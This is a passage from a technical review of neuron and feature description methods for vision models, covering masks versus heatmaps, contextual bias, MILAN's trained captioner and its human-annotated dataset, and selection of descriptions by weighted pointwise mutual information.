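A heatmap keeps the whole image visible. Ferrando and colleagues tested a version in which a green overlay marks the patches where the feature is active. They prompted the explainer, a vision-language model, to describe the highlighted element and ignore the overlay. They compared this with blacking out the inactive patches, using the same explainer and the top five images in both cases.

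They scored the descriptions in four ways. For IoU, they had a segmentation model mark the described thing in a fresh set of top images, then compared the marked areas with the feature's active patches. For AUROC, they had an image generator draw pictures from the description, then compared these with random photographs. The synthetic activation score is the feature's average activation on those generated pictures. The CLIP score is the similarity between the description and the active parts of the top images. Each cell of the table gives the score with masks first, then the score with heatmaps.

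| Measure | Gemma 3, middle layer | Gemma 3, later layer | InternVL3, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.211 / 0.198 | 0.194 / 0.186 | 0.224 / 0.201 |
| AUROC | 0.723 / 0.791 | 0.782 / 0.857 | 0.768 / 0.775 |
| Synthetic activation | 0.330 / 0.364 | 1.453 / 1.609 | 0.187 / 0.183 |
| CLIP | 0.190 / 0.187 | 0.188 / 0.187 | 0.199 / 0.187 |

Masks score higher on IoU and CLIP for both encoders. On the generated pictures, heatmaps score clearly higher for Gemma 3, but the two score almost the same for InternVL3. The paper's significance tests compare ways of producing descriptions, not masks with heatmaps, so the smallest differences may be noise.

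The IoU differences are small partly because even an irrelevant description has an IoU well above zero. As a control on 1,000 Gemma 3 features, Ferrando and colleagues generated descriptions from random directions in place of the real features. These had an IoU of 0.149 and an AUROC of 0.439, while descriptions from masked top images had 0.206 and 0.740 on the same features. In Gemma 3's middle layer, the gap between masks and heatmaps is 0.013 for IoU and 0.068 for AUROC. Each gap is a little under a quarter of the difference between the random and real scores, so on this scale the advantage of masks on one measure is about as large as the advantage of heatmaps on the other.

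The measures probably disagree because they treat context differently. IoU and CLIP similarity compare the description with the active patches alone, which are also what a masked explainer receives. AUROC uses generated pictures, which are complete scenes. Suppose a feature responds to branches and the explainer writes "a bird on a branch". The segmentation model may mark the bird and miss many of the active patches, which lowers the IoU. But the image generator will also draw the branch, which will activate the feature, so the AUROC will be high even though the description wrongly emphasizes the bird.

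A more favourable explanation for the heatmaps' higher AUROC is that seeing the whole picture may help the explainer recognise what the active patches belong to. It might then write "antlers" where it would write "curved brown shapes" from the masked version. Both effects could be present, and average scores can't separate them.

### Birds and branches

Ferrando and colleagues looked for contextual bias directly. They generated descriptions without photographs by steering, which means adding a feature to the encoder's activations while it processes a blank image and prompting the model for a description. They then selected the 300 features whose steering and top-image descriptions differed most in IoU. For one feature, the top images led to "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering led to a description of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries.

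They had Gemma 3 27B sort the descriptions into "background", "animal" and "other", then counted the features whose description from steering was labeled "background" and whose description from the top images was labeled "animal".

| Encoder | Marking | Features described as animals instead of background | Share of the 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Masks | 23 | 7.7% |
| Gemma 3 | Heatmaps | 125 | 47.7% as printed; 125 of 300 is 41.7% |
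| InternVL3 | Masks | 19 | 6.3% |
| InternVL3 | Heatmaps | 125 | 41.7% |

The count and the percentage for Gemma 3 with heatmaps can't both be right, because 47.7% would be 143 features. With either figure, the error is at least five times as common with heatmaps as with masks.

Ferrando and colleagues chose the 300 features because the two descriptions of each scored so differently, so heatmaps do not cause this error for 40% of all features. The 125 cases are 1.6% of the 7,690 features that are ever active in Gemma 3's middle layer. There may be more cases among the remaining features, but Ferrando and colleagues did not count them. It is also unclear whether they selected the 300 separately for masks and for heatmaps. If they did, the table compares the worst cases for one marking with the worst cases for the other.

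The count also treats the steering description as correct, so a feature that really responds to birds would count as an error if steering produced "branches". Ferrando and colleagues inspected this group by hand and report that the background descriptions were often accurate, so it is unlikely that most of the 125 cases are steering mistakes. They do not give an error rate for steering.

Even with these problems, the difference between masks and heatmaps is too large to dismiss. It is also larger than the effect of the improvement that Ferrando and colleagues propose, steering the model while it processes the top images. With heatmaps, steering lowers the count for Gemma 3 from 125 to 116, whereas switching to masks lowers it to 23.

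Animals are a likely wrong answer in this experiment because they account for about 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the labelled animal is usually in the middle of the photograph. Many of the top images for a feature that responds to branches, snow or wire fencing will therefore have an animal in front. With a probe dataset of street scenes, the wrong answers would probably be cars and pedestrians.

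Masks do not remove contextual bias completely. Hernandez and colleagues report a failure in which people described the marked regions as "the crowd", while MILAN produced "Athletes". MILAN processes the whole image before it applies the mask, so information about the athletes can reach the positions that show the crowd. Blacking out the athletes first would have prevented that, but an explainer can still guess at what the black area hides, because a blurred crowd behind a running track suggests athletes.

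### How well explainers follow the marking

A heatmap works only if the explainer connects the coloured area with the instruction to describe it. Heatmaps are a form of region prompting, which directs a vision-language model to part of an image by drawing on it. Shtedritski and colleagues showed in 2023 that drawing a red circle around an object makes CLIP match the image to texts about that object. In 2024, however, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that the leading models of the time often failed to identify which letter of a word was circled. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither required a model to find what several marked images have in common.

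The animal counts are more relevant to neuron description. In each of the 125 cases, a green overlay showed where in the image the feature was active, and the explainer named the animal in the image. The overlay may have covered part of the animal in some of these pictures, since patches along the animal's outline also contain background. More often, the explainer probably gave too little weight to the overlay. The explainers in this experiment, Gemma 3 27B and InternVL3-14B, are also far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may do better.

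Researchers could measure how much of the contextual bias comes from the explainer alone by testing it without any neurons. They could take photographs with labelled objects, put the green overlay on a known background region in five of them, and ask the explainer what the highlighted regions share. They could then mark each answer right or wrong and use the error rate as the measure.

The overlay's green patches also change the apparent colour of the region they mark, which matters for a feature that responds to red or to skin tones. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore the overlay, but the original colour may still be hard to recover. An outline around the region would leave the colours intact but would not show where in the region the activation was strongest.

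### When the cause lies outside the marked patches

Masks, crops and heatmaps all mark the positions where the unit is active, on the assumption that the cause is there too. In a transformer, it may not be. In a simplified form with a single attention head, a self-attention layer updates the vector h_i of patch i to

h_i′ = h_i + Σ_j a_ij V h_j,

where V is a learned matrix and a_ij is the weight that patch i gives to patch j. The sum covers every patch in the image. A patch of floor that gives most of its weight to a patch of spilled pills will carry information about pills, which would explain why the "Despair" feature was active on the floor. Blacking out the inactive patches would hide the pills and leave the explainer with a picture of the floor.

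A unit's activation can also depend on parts of the image both inside and outside the marked region. Han and colleagues describe a "roaring face" feature that needs the eyes and nose as well as the open mouth, although its activation map suggests that it responds just to open mouths. An explainer shown only the mouth would describe the feature too broadly, and nothing in the masked image would reveal the error.

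Their method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), instead marks the image patches that caused the feature to activate. It uses attribution, a family of techniques for estimating how much each part of an input contributed to an output, and treats the feature's activation at one patch as the output. In tests that inserted patches into an image, the patches CaFE ranked highest were better at restoring or suppressing the activation than the patches where the feature was most active.

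A mask built from such a ranking would show the explainer the pills rather than the floor. MILAN, Describe-and-Dissect and the pipelines of Zhang and Ferrando all use activation instead, which they have already computed. Attribution needs at least one extra pass through the model for each image and feature. With five images for each of Zhang and colleagues' 131,072 features, that is more than 650,000 passes.

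A check that needs less compute is to run the masked image back through the model that contains the feature. If the activation stays high, the visible patches are enough to cause it. If it drops sharply, the mask has probably hidden something the feature depends on, although large black areas are unusual inputs and could lower the activation on their own. Attribution would then be needed only for features that fail this check.

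A heatmap leaves the pills in the picture but highlights the floor, so an explainer that follows the overlay closely will still describe the floor. One that pays more attention to the rest of the scene might mention the pills, so the habit that produces "bird" for a branch feature could help here. If hidden causes were the main reason heatmaps score higher on AUROC, the heatmaps' advantage should grow in later layers, after self-attention has mixed the patches more times. In Gemma 3 it grew only from 0.068 in the middle layer to 0.075 in the later one, so hidden causes probably explain little of it.

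## Training a captioner on human descriptions of neurons

After researchers choose and mark the top images, an explainer has to describe what the marked regions share. In 2022 the usual captioning models described one picture at a time, so Hernandez and colleagues trained their own captioner for MILAN. To train it, they first needed thousands of human descriptions of units.

### Why ordinary captions were unsuitable

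Each caption in large existing datasets such as MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions describes the scene in a single picture. A caption like "a brown cow standing in a field" doesn't describe what the grass beside the cow has in common with patches of 14 other photographs. Such captions also tend to leave out edges, textures and colour patterns, which many units in early layers respond to. Hernandez and colleagues say that an earlier project used an off-the-shelf captioner to describe clusters of images, and that its descriptions missed low-level visual similarities.

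A later system, DeViL, gives an idea of what happens when a captioner is trained on ordinary captions. Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023) trained it on three million captioned web images to describe what a vision network encodes at one position in one image. For a position on a motorcycle, it produced "the most popular motorcycle in the world", and for one on a candle, "this is a candle that i have been using for a while". Both are fluent web captions, but the network's activations could not have supported either claim.

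### 60,000 descriptions at eight cents each

Hernandez and colleagues built their own dataset, MILANNOTATIONS. They took its image regions from real units so that the regions would resemble those MILAN would later describe. They collected 15 masked images for each of 20,272 units in seven models. Six of the models are versions of AlexNet, ResNet152 and the image generator BigGAN, with one version of each trained on ImageNet and another on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The seventh is DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, from which they took the first 100 units in each of 12 layers.

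Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, described each unit, which makes about 60,800 descriptions. (On the project page, Hernandez and colleagues give 17,000 units and nearly 60,000 descriptions. Three descriptions for each of 17,000 units would be only 51,000, so the paper's count is more likely to be right.)

The workers had to summarise everything in the highlighted regions in one sentence, without mentioning the highlighting. To qualify, they needed at least 100 approved tasks and an acceptance rate of at least 95%, and they had to pass a short test. In the test, they had to pick the best description for two units from VGG-16, a network outside the dataset. This would screen out people who misunderstood the task, but it didn't require them to write anything.

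Annotators earned $0.08 per description. Early trials took about 30 seconds each, so the pay came to about $9.60 an hour, above the US federal minimum wage. That pace allows about two seconds per image, including typing, so the descriptions are first impressions of each unit.

The whole dataset would have cost about $4,900 before the marketplace's fees. At the same rate, three descriptions for each of Zhang and colleagues' 131,072 dictionary features would cost about $31,000 and take about 3,300 hours. With a trained captioner, researchers don't have to pay for human descriptions again for every new model.

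### How far the annotators agree

Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement by computing the BERTScore between different people's descriptions of the same unit.

| Network | Training images | Units | Agreement (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 1,152 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet | Places365 | 1,376 | 0.27 |
| ResNet152 | ImageNet | 3,904 | 0.21 |
| ResNet152 | Places365 | 3,904 | 0.17 |
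| BigGAN | ImageNet | 3,744 | 0.26 |
| BigGAN | Places365 | 4,992 | 0.24 |
| DINO | ImageNet | 1,200 | 0.23 |

These scores are low, which suggests that Hernandez and colleagues rescaled BERTScore, as researchers often do, so that unrelated sentences score about 0 and identical ones score 1. If so, two people's descriptions of the same unit scored much closer to unrelated sentences than to identical ones.

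Some of the disagreement is probably a matter of style. *MAMI* (Fauzulhaq, Parwitayasa et al., 2024) includes an annotation that begins "the tops of buildings, windows, part of the middle of a pizza" and continues with chairs, a table, the arm of a shirt and a wall decoration. This worker listed what was in each image, which is a reasonable reading of "summarize everything". Another worker could describe the same regions as "the tops of things". Both descriptions would be correct, and the second would be far more useful as a description of the unit, but the BERTScore between them would be poor.

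Other disagreements are about what the images show. If a unit's regions contain both hands and forearms, one person may write "hands" and another "arms". Some units' top images have no obvious common element, so three people will probably find three different ones. The average score doesn't separate these cases, so we can't use it to work out how many descriptions are wrong.

The annotations still carry information about the units. In the ImageNet version of AlexNet, adjectives fall from 24.3% of the words for the first layer to 10.2% for the fifth, while nouns rise from 37.5% to 46.0%. BigGAN's layers run in the opposite direction, from a coarse code to a finished image, and adjectives rise from 7.8% of the words for the first layer to 22.8% for the last. We would expect this if the layers nearest the image represent colours and textures and the others represent objects. The workers saw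 only images, so the pattern can't come from their knowing which layer a unit was in.

### From 15 masked images to one phrase

MILAN's captioner is a modified version of Show, Attend and Tell, a 2015 model for captioning single images. The original model converts an image into one vector per location, then generates a caption, weighting the locations differently for each word. Hernandez and colleagues kept the caption generator but changed the vectors so that each represents a whole image, one of the 15 that activate the unit most.

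To make these vectors, they run each image through an encoder, a ResNet-101 classifier trained on ImageNet whose weights stay fixed. They record its channels at five depths: the first convolution and the four main blocks that follow. The early channels carry colours and textures, and the late ones carry objects and scenes. They then shrink the unit's mask to the size of each channel's grid and use it to weight the values. For image x_j with mask m_j, channel c contributes the number

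v_j,c = Σ_p m_j(p) · g_c(x_j, p),

where g_c(x_j, p) is the channel's value at position p.

Suppose the grid has four positions, and the encoder has one channel for grassy texture and one for fur. The mask covers all of the first position and half of the second.

| Position | Mask | Grass channel | Fur channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
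| Plain sum | | 10 | 12 |
| Masked sum | | 5 | 0.5 |

The image looks slightly more like fur than grass without the mask, but with the mask the grass value is ten times the fur value. The formula as printed takes a sum instead of an average, so a larger mask gives larger numbers even for the same content. Dividing by the total mask weight, here 1.5, would remove that effect.

ResNet-101 has 64, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels at the five depths, so each image becomes a vector of 3,904 numbers. The sum discards the region's position in the image, but the late channels still carry some information about its surroundings. Hernandez and colleagues deliberately aimed for "most (but not exclusive)" attention to the active region. The surrounding context helps with the grass unit but also allowed the "Athletes" error.

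The decoder that writes the text is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was already old-fashioned in 2022. It produces one word at a time and keeps a running summary s of what it has written so far. Before each word, it gives every image a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

e_j = aᵀ tanh(W s + U v_j),  α_j = exp(e_j) / Σ_k exp(e_k).

The vector a and the matrices W and U are learned during training. The decoder predicts the next word from s, the previous word and the weighted average Σ_j α_j v_j. It generates at most 15 words.

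The weights change from word to word, so the decoder can use some images for "dog" and others for "cupcakes". Training includes a penalty that is smallest when all 15 images receive the same total weight over the whole description, which discourages the decoder from relying on two or three of them. This doesn't always work. For example, MILAN's description of a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

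Hernandez and colleagues train only the captioner's decoder on MILANNOTATIONS, to predict each next word of the human descriptions. They hold out 10% of the training data and stop when the BLEU score on it, which counts matching words and short word sequences, has not improved for four passes through the data. They also train a second, text-only LSTM to estimate how common a description is regardless of the unit, which MILAN needs for choosing between candidates by pointwise mutual information.

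The captioner uses only images and masks from the model under study. This makes it easy to apply to a new network, but it can detect a difference between images only if the ResNet-101 encoder represents that difference.

### What the captioner learned to write

Hernandez and colleagues trained MILAN 13 times on different parts of the dataset and compared its descriptions of the remaining units with those written by people.

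| | Human descriptions | MILAN's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Distinct words | 4,597 | 1,002 |
| Nouns | 48.7% | 51.9% |
| Adjectives | 9.4% | 19.8% |
| Prepositions | 10.9% | 11.1% |

The two collections are similar in size, with about 60,800 human descriptions and 51,585 from MILAN, so size doesn't explain the difference in vocabulary. The difference is also larger than it looks, because MILAN's 1,002 words come from 13 separately trained captioners, none of which used more than 376 distinct words. The captioner trained on the ImageNet models and tested on the Places365 models described 10,272 units with 271 distinct words, averaging 2.2 words per unit.

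The share of adjectives doubles partly because MILAN's descriptions are shorter. Multiplying the shares by the lengths gives about 0.42 adjectives per human description and 0.53 per MILAN description, a modest increase. Nouns fall from about 2.2 to 1.4 per description, and prepositions from 0.49 to 0.30. The drop in prepositions matters most because words like "around", "on" and "below" express relations, which were a main reason for using free text. MILAN can write "grass around animals", but it describes relations less often than people do.

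This is roughly what one would expect from the training data. When three people describe a unit in three different ways, the safest prediction is a phrase that loosely fits many units. MILAN's description of one BigGAN unit was "Similar color patterns", where a person had written "sea life". A search for probable text also favours short phrases, because each extra word multiplies the phrase's probability by a number below 1. Choosing by mutual information works against generic phrases, but the output is still short. Some errors are specific rather than vague. MILAN's description of one AlexNet unit was "Noodle dishes", though the unit responds to various yellow and green things, including brass instruments.

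A small vocabulary is less of a problem for someone who wants to find units of a certain kind, as long as MILAN describes those units with the same few words. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on images, half of which had the correct class name written in the corner, then tested it on images with random, usually wrong, names. Accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% without the misleading text. They searched MILAN's descriptions of 1,024 units for "text", "word" or "letter" and found 300 matching units. Deleting 13 of them raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, while a similar procedure that ignored the descriptions gained less than 1 point. They used the misleading test images to decide how many units to delete. When they made that decision without those images, the gain was 3.1 points.

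Hernandez and colleagues also deleted the units of a ResNet18 in order of how many adjectives their descriptions contained, and accuracy fell faster than with a random order. They take this as a sign that units for attributes are important to the network. This result is harder to interpret, because MILAN generates the adjectives and may add them when the top images have no obvious object in common. The units could then be important for another reason, such as being in early layers, where such descriptions are most common. Repeating the deletions within a single layer would help distinguish these explanations.

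### Later captioners trained on the same data

In DeViL, Dani and colleagues replace the LSTM with OPT-125M, a small pre-trained language model, and leave its weights unchanged. They train a transformer to convert vision features into ten vectors. OPT receives these vectors in place of the first words of a text and generates the rest. They built DeViL for single images, but for MILANNOTATIONS they pooled the features of a unit's 15 masked images.

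Averaged over the same 13 tests, DeViL had a BERTScore of 0.382, compared with 0.362 for MILAN and 0.381 for ClipCap, an earlier captioner that also feeds image features to a pre-trained language model. DeViL got this score with a CLIP image encoder, but it scored 0.384 with MILAN's own ResNet-101 encoder, so the improvement over MILAN doesn't come from better vision features. The pre-trained language model is the most likely cause, since ClipCap has a different design but scores almost the same.

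The improvement is also uneven. With the ResNet-101 encoder, DeViL scores higher than MILAN on ten of the 13 tests, but about a third of the total gain comes from one of them, the Places365 version of ResNet152, where the score rises from 0.28 to 0.37. DeViL and ClipCap differ by 0.001, which is too little to rank them, although DeViL leads on other measures, with a BLEU of 6.28 against 3.99.

All these averages are higher than the agreement between annotators, which was at most 0.27. This doesn't show that the models describe units better than people do, because a short, typical phrase can be closer to each of three descriptions than the three are to each other, just as an average is closer to most of the numbers than they are to one another. A model can also score lower for correctly mentioning something the annotators left out. For one unit, DeViL wrote "hands and arms", and the arms are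 visible in the masked images, but the human annotations mention only hands.

MAMI keeps MILAN's LSTM and changes how it weights the images. Fauzulhaq and colleagues compute attention in three ways and add the results, aiming to better handle long annotations, which can reach 47 words. They used only the Places365 half of the data because the ImageNet images do not come with the dataset. For comparison, they retrained MILAN on their own split.

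On the combined data, MAMI had a BERTScore of 0.481, compared with 0.473 for the retrained MILAN, and a BLEU score of 17.7, compared with 14.6. On each of the three networks alone, at least one of the simpler attention methods had a higher BERTScore than MAMI. Small differences in these scores are also hard to trust, because the retrained MILAN scored 0.40 on AlexNet, where Hernandez and colleagues had reported 0.47. That gap, which came from a different split and different training settings, is about nine times as large as MAMI's BERTScore gain on the combined data.

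Fauzulhaq and colleagues' examples also suggest that a description can match the annotation more closely but be less accurate. For the images that the worker described with a long list of tops, MILAN produced "Roofs and roofs" and MAMI produced "Pizza and roofs". The annotation mentions pizza, so the word counts as a match, but it seems to come from only one of the 15 images. "Roofs and roofs" is clumsy but probably closer to what the unit responds to.

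### Why researchers stopped training captioners for vision units

*Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) objects that captioners trained on MILANNOTATIONS do something closer to image captioning than to explaining a model. The objection has some merit, because MILAN would give the same description to two units with the same top images and masks, however differently they behave on other images. But the same is true of any explainer that receives only exemplars, trained or not.

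The paper also objects that such captioners do worse when moved to a different kind of network, such as from a ResNet to a vision transformer, but the scores on MILANNOTATIONS give this little support. MILAN scored 0.34 when trained on convolutional units and tested on transformer units, within the 0.28 to 0.35 range for transfers between AlexNet and ResNet152.

The more practical reason is that general models improved. Bai and colleagues point out that a method that needs no training can switch to a better model when one appears. A captioner fitted to MILANNOTATIONS instead learns to imitate what people typed in 30 seconds. Current work on vision units tends to skip the training. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a prompt and the 25 images that most activate each dictionary feature. No explainer for vision units from 2025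 or 2026 appears to have been trained on unit descriptions.

Trained explainers have instead reappeared for language models, and these don't use top-activating examples. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) add a dictionary feature's direction to a language model's activations and fine-tune the model's later layers to write an explanation of the feature. The trained model also works on features it wasn't trained on, including ones from separately trained autoencoders. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a more general version, in which a language model learns to answer questions about activation vectors inserted into its prompt.

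These explainers receive the direction itself, so they avoid the errors MILAN makes when a probe dataset lacks a concept or a mask is badly placed. The closest method in vision is Ferrando and colleagues' steering, which works only if the vision-language model can describe the added feature without fine-tuning.

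## Selecting descriptions by mutual information

MILAN's captioner can produce many descriptions of a unit, each with a probability. The most probable description is often a phrase like "animals" that would fit hundreds of other units just as well, so Hernandez and colleagues select descriptions by pointwise mutual information (PMI) instead.

### Why the likeliest description is vague

Researchers first met this problem in chatbots. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a network on film subtitles to produce replies. For the question "what is your name", the reply "I don't know" had an average log-probability of −0.91, compared with −1.55 for "My name is Robert". "I don't know" is a possible reply to almost any question, and it appears in 0.45% of the training sentences.

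Image captioners have the same tendency. *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) paired the five most common captions in a training set, such as "a man holding a tennis racquet on a tennis court", with photographs that lacked at least one of the objects named. On 73% of the photographs, a captioner gave one of these wrong captions a higher probability than one of the human-written captions. The bar for counting a photograph is low, because only one of its five human captions has to be less probable than a wrong one, but the figure is still high.

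Bayes' theorem shows where the tendency comes from. For a description d and an exemplar set E,

log p(d|E) = log p(E|d) + log p(d) − log p(E).

The first term on the right measures how well the description predicts these exemplars. The second measures how common the description is for units in general. The third is the same for every description, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A description can therefore get a high probability just by being common, even if it fits the exemplars only loosely.

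Synonyms probably add to the problem. One annotator might write "dog noses" and another "snouts of dogs", so the captioner splits the probability of the specific answer among several phrasings, while there are few other ways to say "animals".

### From PMI to weighted PMI

Subtracting log p(d) from both sides removes the advantage of common phrases. The result is the pointwise mutual information:

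pmi(d; E) = log p(d|E) − log p(d) = log p(E|d) − log p(E).

The description with the highest PMI is the one that makes the exemplars most probable. If annotators are evenly split between the synonyms "dog noses" and "snouts of dogs", each phrase has half the conditional probability and half the prior it would have if they all used that phrase, so its PMI is the same.

But maximising PMI directly tends to produce clumsy text. Words like "the" are common everywhere, so leaving them out raises the score. Li and colleagues call the subtracted term an anti-language model because it penalises fluent text as well as generic text. Hernandez and colleagues reduce the penalty with a weight λ:

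wpmi(d) = log p(d|E) − λ log p(d).

Using Bayes' theorem to replace log p(d) gives

wpmi(d) = (1 − λ) log p(d|E) + λ log p(E|d) − λ log p(E).

λ = 0 gives ordinary captioning, λ = 1 gives unweighted PMI, and values in between mix the two. MILAN uses λ = 0.2.

The table shows how the choice of λ changes the winner, using invented log-probabilities for a unit that responds to dog noses.

| Description | Given the exemplars | Prior | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 |
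|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animals" | −2.0 | −3.0 | **−2.0** | −1.4 | 1.0 |
| "dog noses" | −2.6 | −7.0 | −2.6 | **−1.2** | 4.4 |
| a garbled string | −9.0 | −20.0 | −9.0 | −5.0 | **11.0** |

If the logarithms are natural, the exemplars make "animals" 2.7 times as probable as usual and "dog noses" 81 times. They make the garbled string, a useless description, about 60,000 times as probable, but only because its prior is about two in a billion. In this example, "dog noses" scores highest for any λ between about 0.15 and 0.49.

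### Estimating the two terms and searching

MILAN's captioner estimates p(d|E), and a text-only LSTM trained on the same annotations estimates p(d). Both predict one word at a time, so the log-probability of a description is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words.

Weighted PMI only partly offsets the captioner's bias toward short phrases. Apart from the effect of the end-of-text marker, an extra word raises the score only if its probability given the exemplars exceeds its prior probability to the power λ. For a word with a prior of 0.001, that threshold is about 0.25 at λ = 0.2 but only 0.001 at λ = 1. With the smaller λ, a fairly rare word like "noses" must therefore be quite probable given the images to raise the score.

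Nobody can score every possible string, so Hernandez and colleagues use beam search on p(d|E). At each step, the search extends its partial descriptions by one word and keeps the 50 most probable results. They then rerank the final 50 descriptions by weighted PMI and choose the highest-scoring one.

The order of the stages matters because the first one removes most nonsense. The garbled string in the example has a probability of about one in 8,000 given the exemplars, so it would reach the reranking only if fewer than 50 candidates were more probable. If the string were eliminated, "dog noses" would score highest even at λ = 1.

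The best description may never reach the list of candidates, a disadvantage Li and colleagues point out in their own reranking. If all 50 candidates are variations on "animals", reranking can only choose among those. Partly for this reason, Li and colleagues used a beam of 200. Wang and colleagues, whose work Hernandez and colleagues cite for the weighting, reranked only ten captions.

Wang and colleagues also chose λ separately for each combination of captioner and language model. The best values ranged from 0.1 to 1.0. With an LSTM as the language model, they were 0.2 for one captioner and 0.1 for the other two. MILAN's value of 0.2 is similar, but there is no reason to expect it to suit a different captioner.

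The method still selects some bad descriptions. Among randomly chosen outputs, Hernandez and colleagues show "Sewer cover, text on a sign, text on a sign, text on". Counting the commas, that is 15 tokens, the decoder's limit, so the decoder was probably repeating itself until it had to stop.

### Agreement with human descriptions

To test whether PMI helps, Hernandez and colleagues trained MILAN on all but one of the annotated networks and used it to describe the units in the one left out. They then replaced weighted PMI with ordinary captioning, which takes the most probable description. They also ran two methods with fixed vocabularies, Network Dissection and Compositional Explanations, which extends it with "and", "or" and "not". They scored the descriptions against the human annotations using BERTScore.

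| Network left out | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Ordinary captioning | Weighted PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

PMI scores higher than ordinary captioning on all four networks, by about 0.05 on average, although the 0.01 gain on the last is too small to mean much. Ordinary captioning scores about 0.08 higher than Network Dissection on average, so most of MILAN's lead over that method comes from the captioner.

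Compositional Explanations scores surprisingly low for a method that can express more than Network Dissection. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to a smaller vocabulary and to complicated formulas that make its labels less precise. BERTScore probably exaggerates the gap too, because people don't describe pictures in logical formulas, so a score near zero doesn't show that the labels are wrong.

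It is also a little surprising that PMI improves agreement with people at all, because making captions more specific usually reduces it. Kornblith, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding image captioning models toward more specific captions*, tested a closely related method called classifier-free guidance, which applies the contrast at every word instead of reranking finished captions. It aims for captions with a high value of

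γ log p(d|image) − (γ − 1) log p(d).

Dividing by γ gives weighted PMI with λ = 1 − 1/γ. At γ = 2 (λ = 0.5), CLIP found the right image from its caption 44.6% of the time, up from 26.5% without guidance. "Car" became "station wagon", and "birds" became "crested cranes". But CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions, fell from 126.1 to 78.6. At γ = 3 (λ ≈ 0.67), the captions became clearly less grammatical.

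Weaker guidance lowered CIDEr only slightly, to 124.1 at γ = 1.2 (λ ≈ 0.17). MILAN's λ of 0.2 is close to this, so a large loss would have been unexpected. PMI may have produced a gain because people's descriptions of units are more detailed than the captioner's most probable phrases, so making the captions slightly more detailed brings them closer to what people write.

Kopf and colleagues object to this kind of test because it compares a description with what people wrote about the top images, not with the unit's behaviour. Hernandez and colleagues present the scores mainly as a sanity check on their trained models. The comparison is good evidence that PMI picks text closer to human descriptions of the top images, but it can't show whether that text is true of the unit.

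### Transfer to new networks

Hernandez and colleagues also tested how well MILAN works on kinds of network missing from its training data. As a baseline, they trained it on 90% of a single network's units and tested it on the rest. Scores ranged from 0.28 for the Places365 version of ResNet152 to 0.52 for the Places365 version of BigGAN.

| What changes | Trained on | Tested on | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
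| Architecture | AlexNet | ResNet152 | 0.28 |
| Architecture | ResNet152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| Architecture | Convolutional networks | Vision transformer (DINO) | 0.34 |
| Dataset | ImageNet | Places365 | 0.30 |
| Dataset | Places365 | ImageNet | 0.33 |
| Task | Classifiers | BigGAN | 0.34 |
| Task | BigGAN | Classifiers | 0.27 |

The score is lowest for training on BigGAN and testing on classifiers, but annotators' descriptions are also harder to match for classifier units. The single-network baseline, weighted by the number of units, averages about 0.34 for classifiers and 0.51 for BigGAN. Relative to that baseline, training on the other task lowers the score by about 0.07 on classifiers and 0.17 on BigGAN. By this measure, transfer is worse from classifiers to BigGAN, even though that score is higher.

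The rows also differ in the amount of training data. The first two compare training on 2,528 annotated AlexNet units with training on 7,808 ResNet152 units, about three times as many. All the tests use networks trained on ImageNet or Places365, so they don't show how MILAN would do on a network trained on X-rays, for example. Hernandez and colleagues warn that the captioner may behave unexpectedly far from its training data.

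### Three failures

Hernandez and colleagues publish three examples of wrong or unhelpful descriptions, each from a different network.

| Network | Human description | MILAN's description |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects | "Noodle dishes" |
| BigGAN | sea life | "Similar color patterns" |
| DINO | the crowd | "Athletes" |

The AlexNet unit's images include brass instruments, which MILAN mislabeled as noodles. PMI can make this kind of error more likely. At λ = 0.2, a phrase with a log prior of −10 gets a bonus of 2.0, while one with a log prior of −3 gets 0.6. The rarer phrase can score higher even if the captioner assigns it only a quarter of the other's probability. The bonus depends only on how rare a phrase is, so it helps a wrong phrase as much as an equally rare correct one, such as "dog noses".

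PMI is meant to prevent vague descriptions such as "similar color patterns". Hernandez and colleagues attribute such descriptions to concepts missing from the training set. If the captioner never learned to connect these images with "sea life", that phrase probably wasn't among the 50 candidates, so reranking could not have selected it.

In the DINO example, MILAN described people outside the marked region. A stronger penalty on generic text wouldn't help, because MILAN's description, "Athletes", is already specific.

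### What PMI cannot correct

MILAN estimates both probabilities from the same 60,800 or so short descriptions. Many specific phrases appear in them once or not at all, so the language model has little data for estimating how rare they are. If it underestimates a phrase's prior by a factor of ten, the phrase's score rises by 0.46 at λ = 0.2 and by 2.3 at λ = 1. In the invented example, "dog noses" scored only 0.2 higher than "animals", so even a modest error in the prior can change which description is selected. The errors are likely to be largest for the rare phrases that PMI favours.

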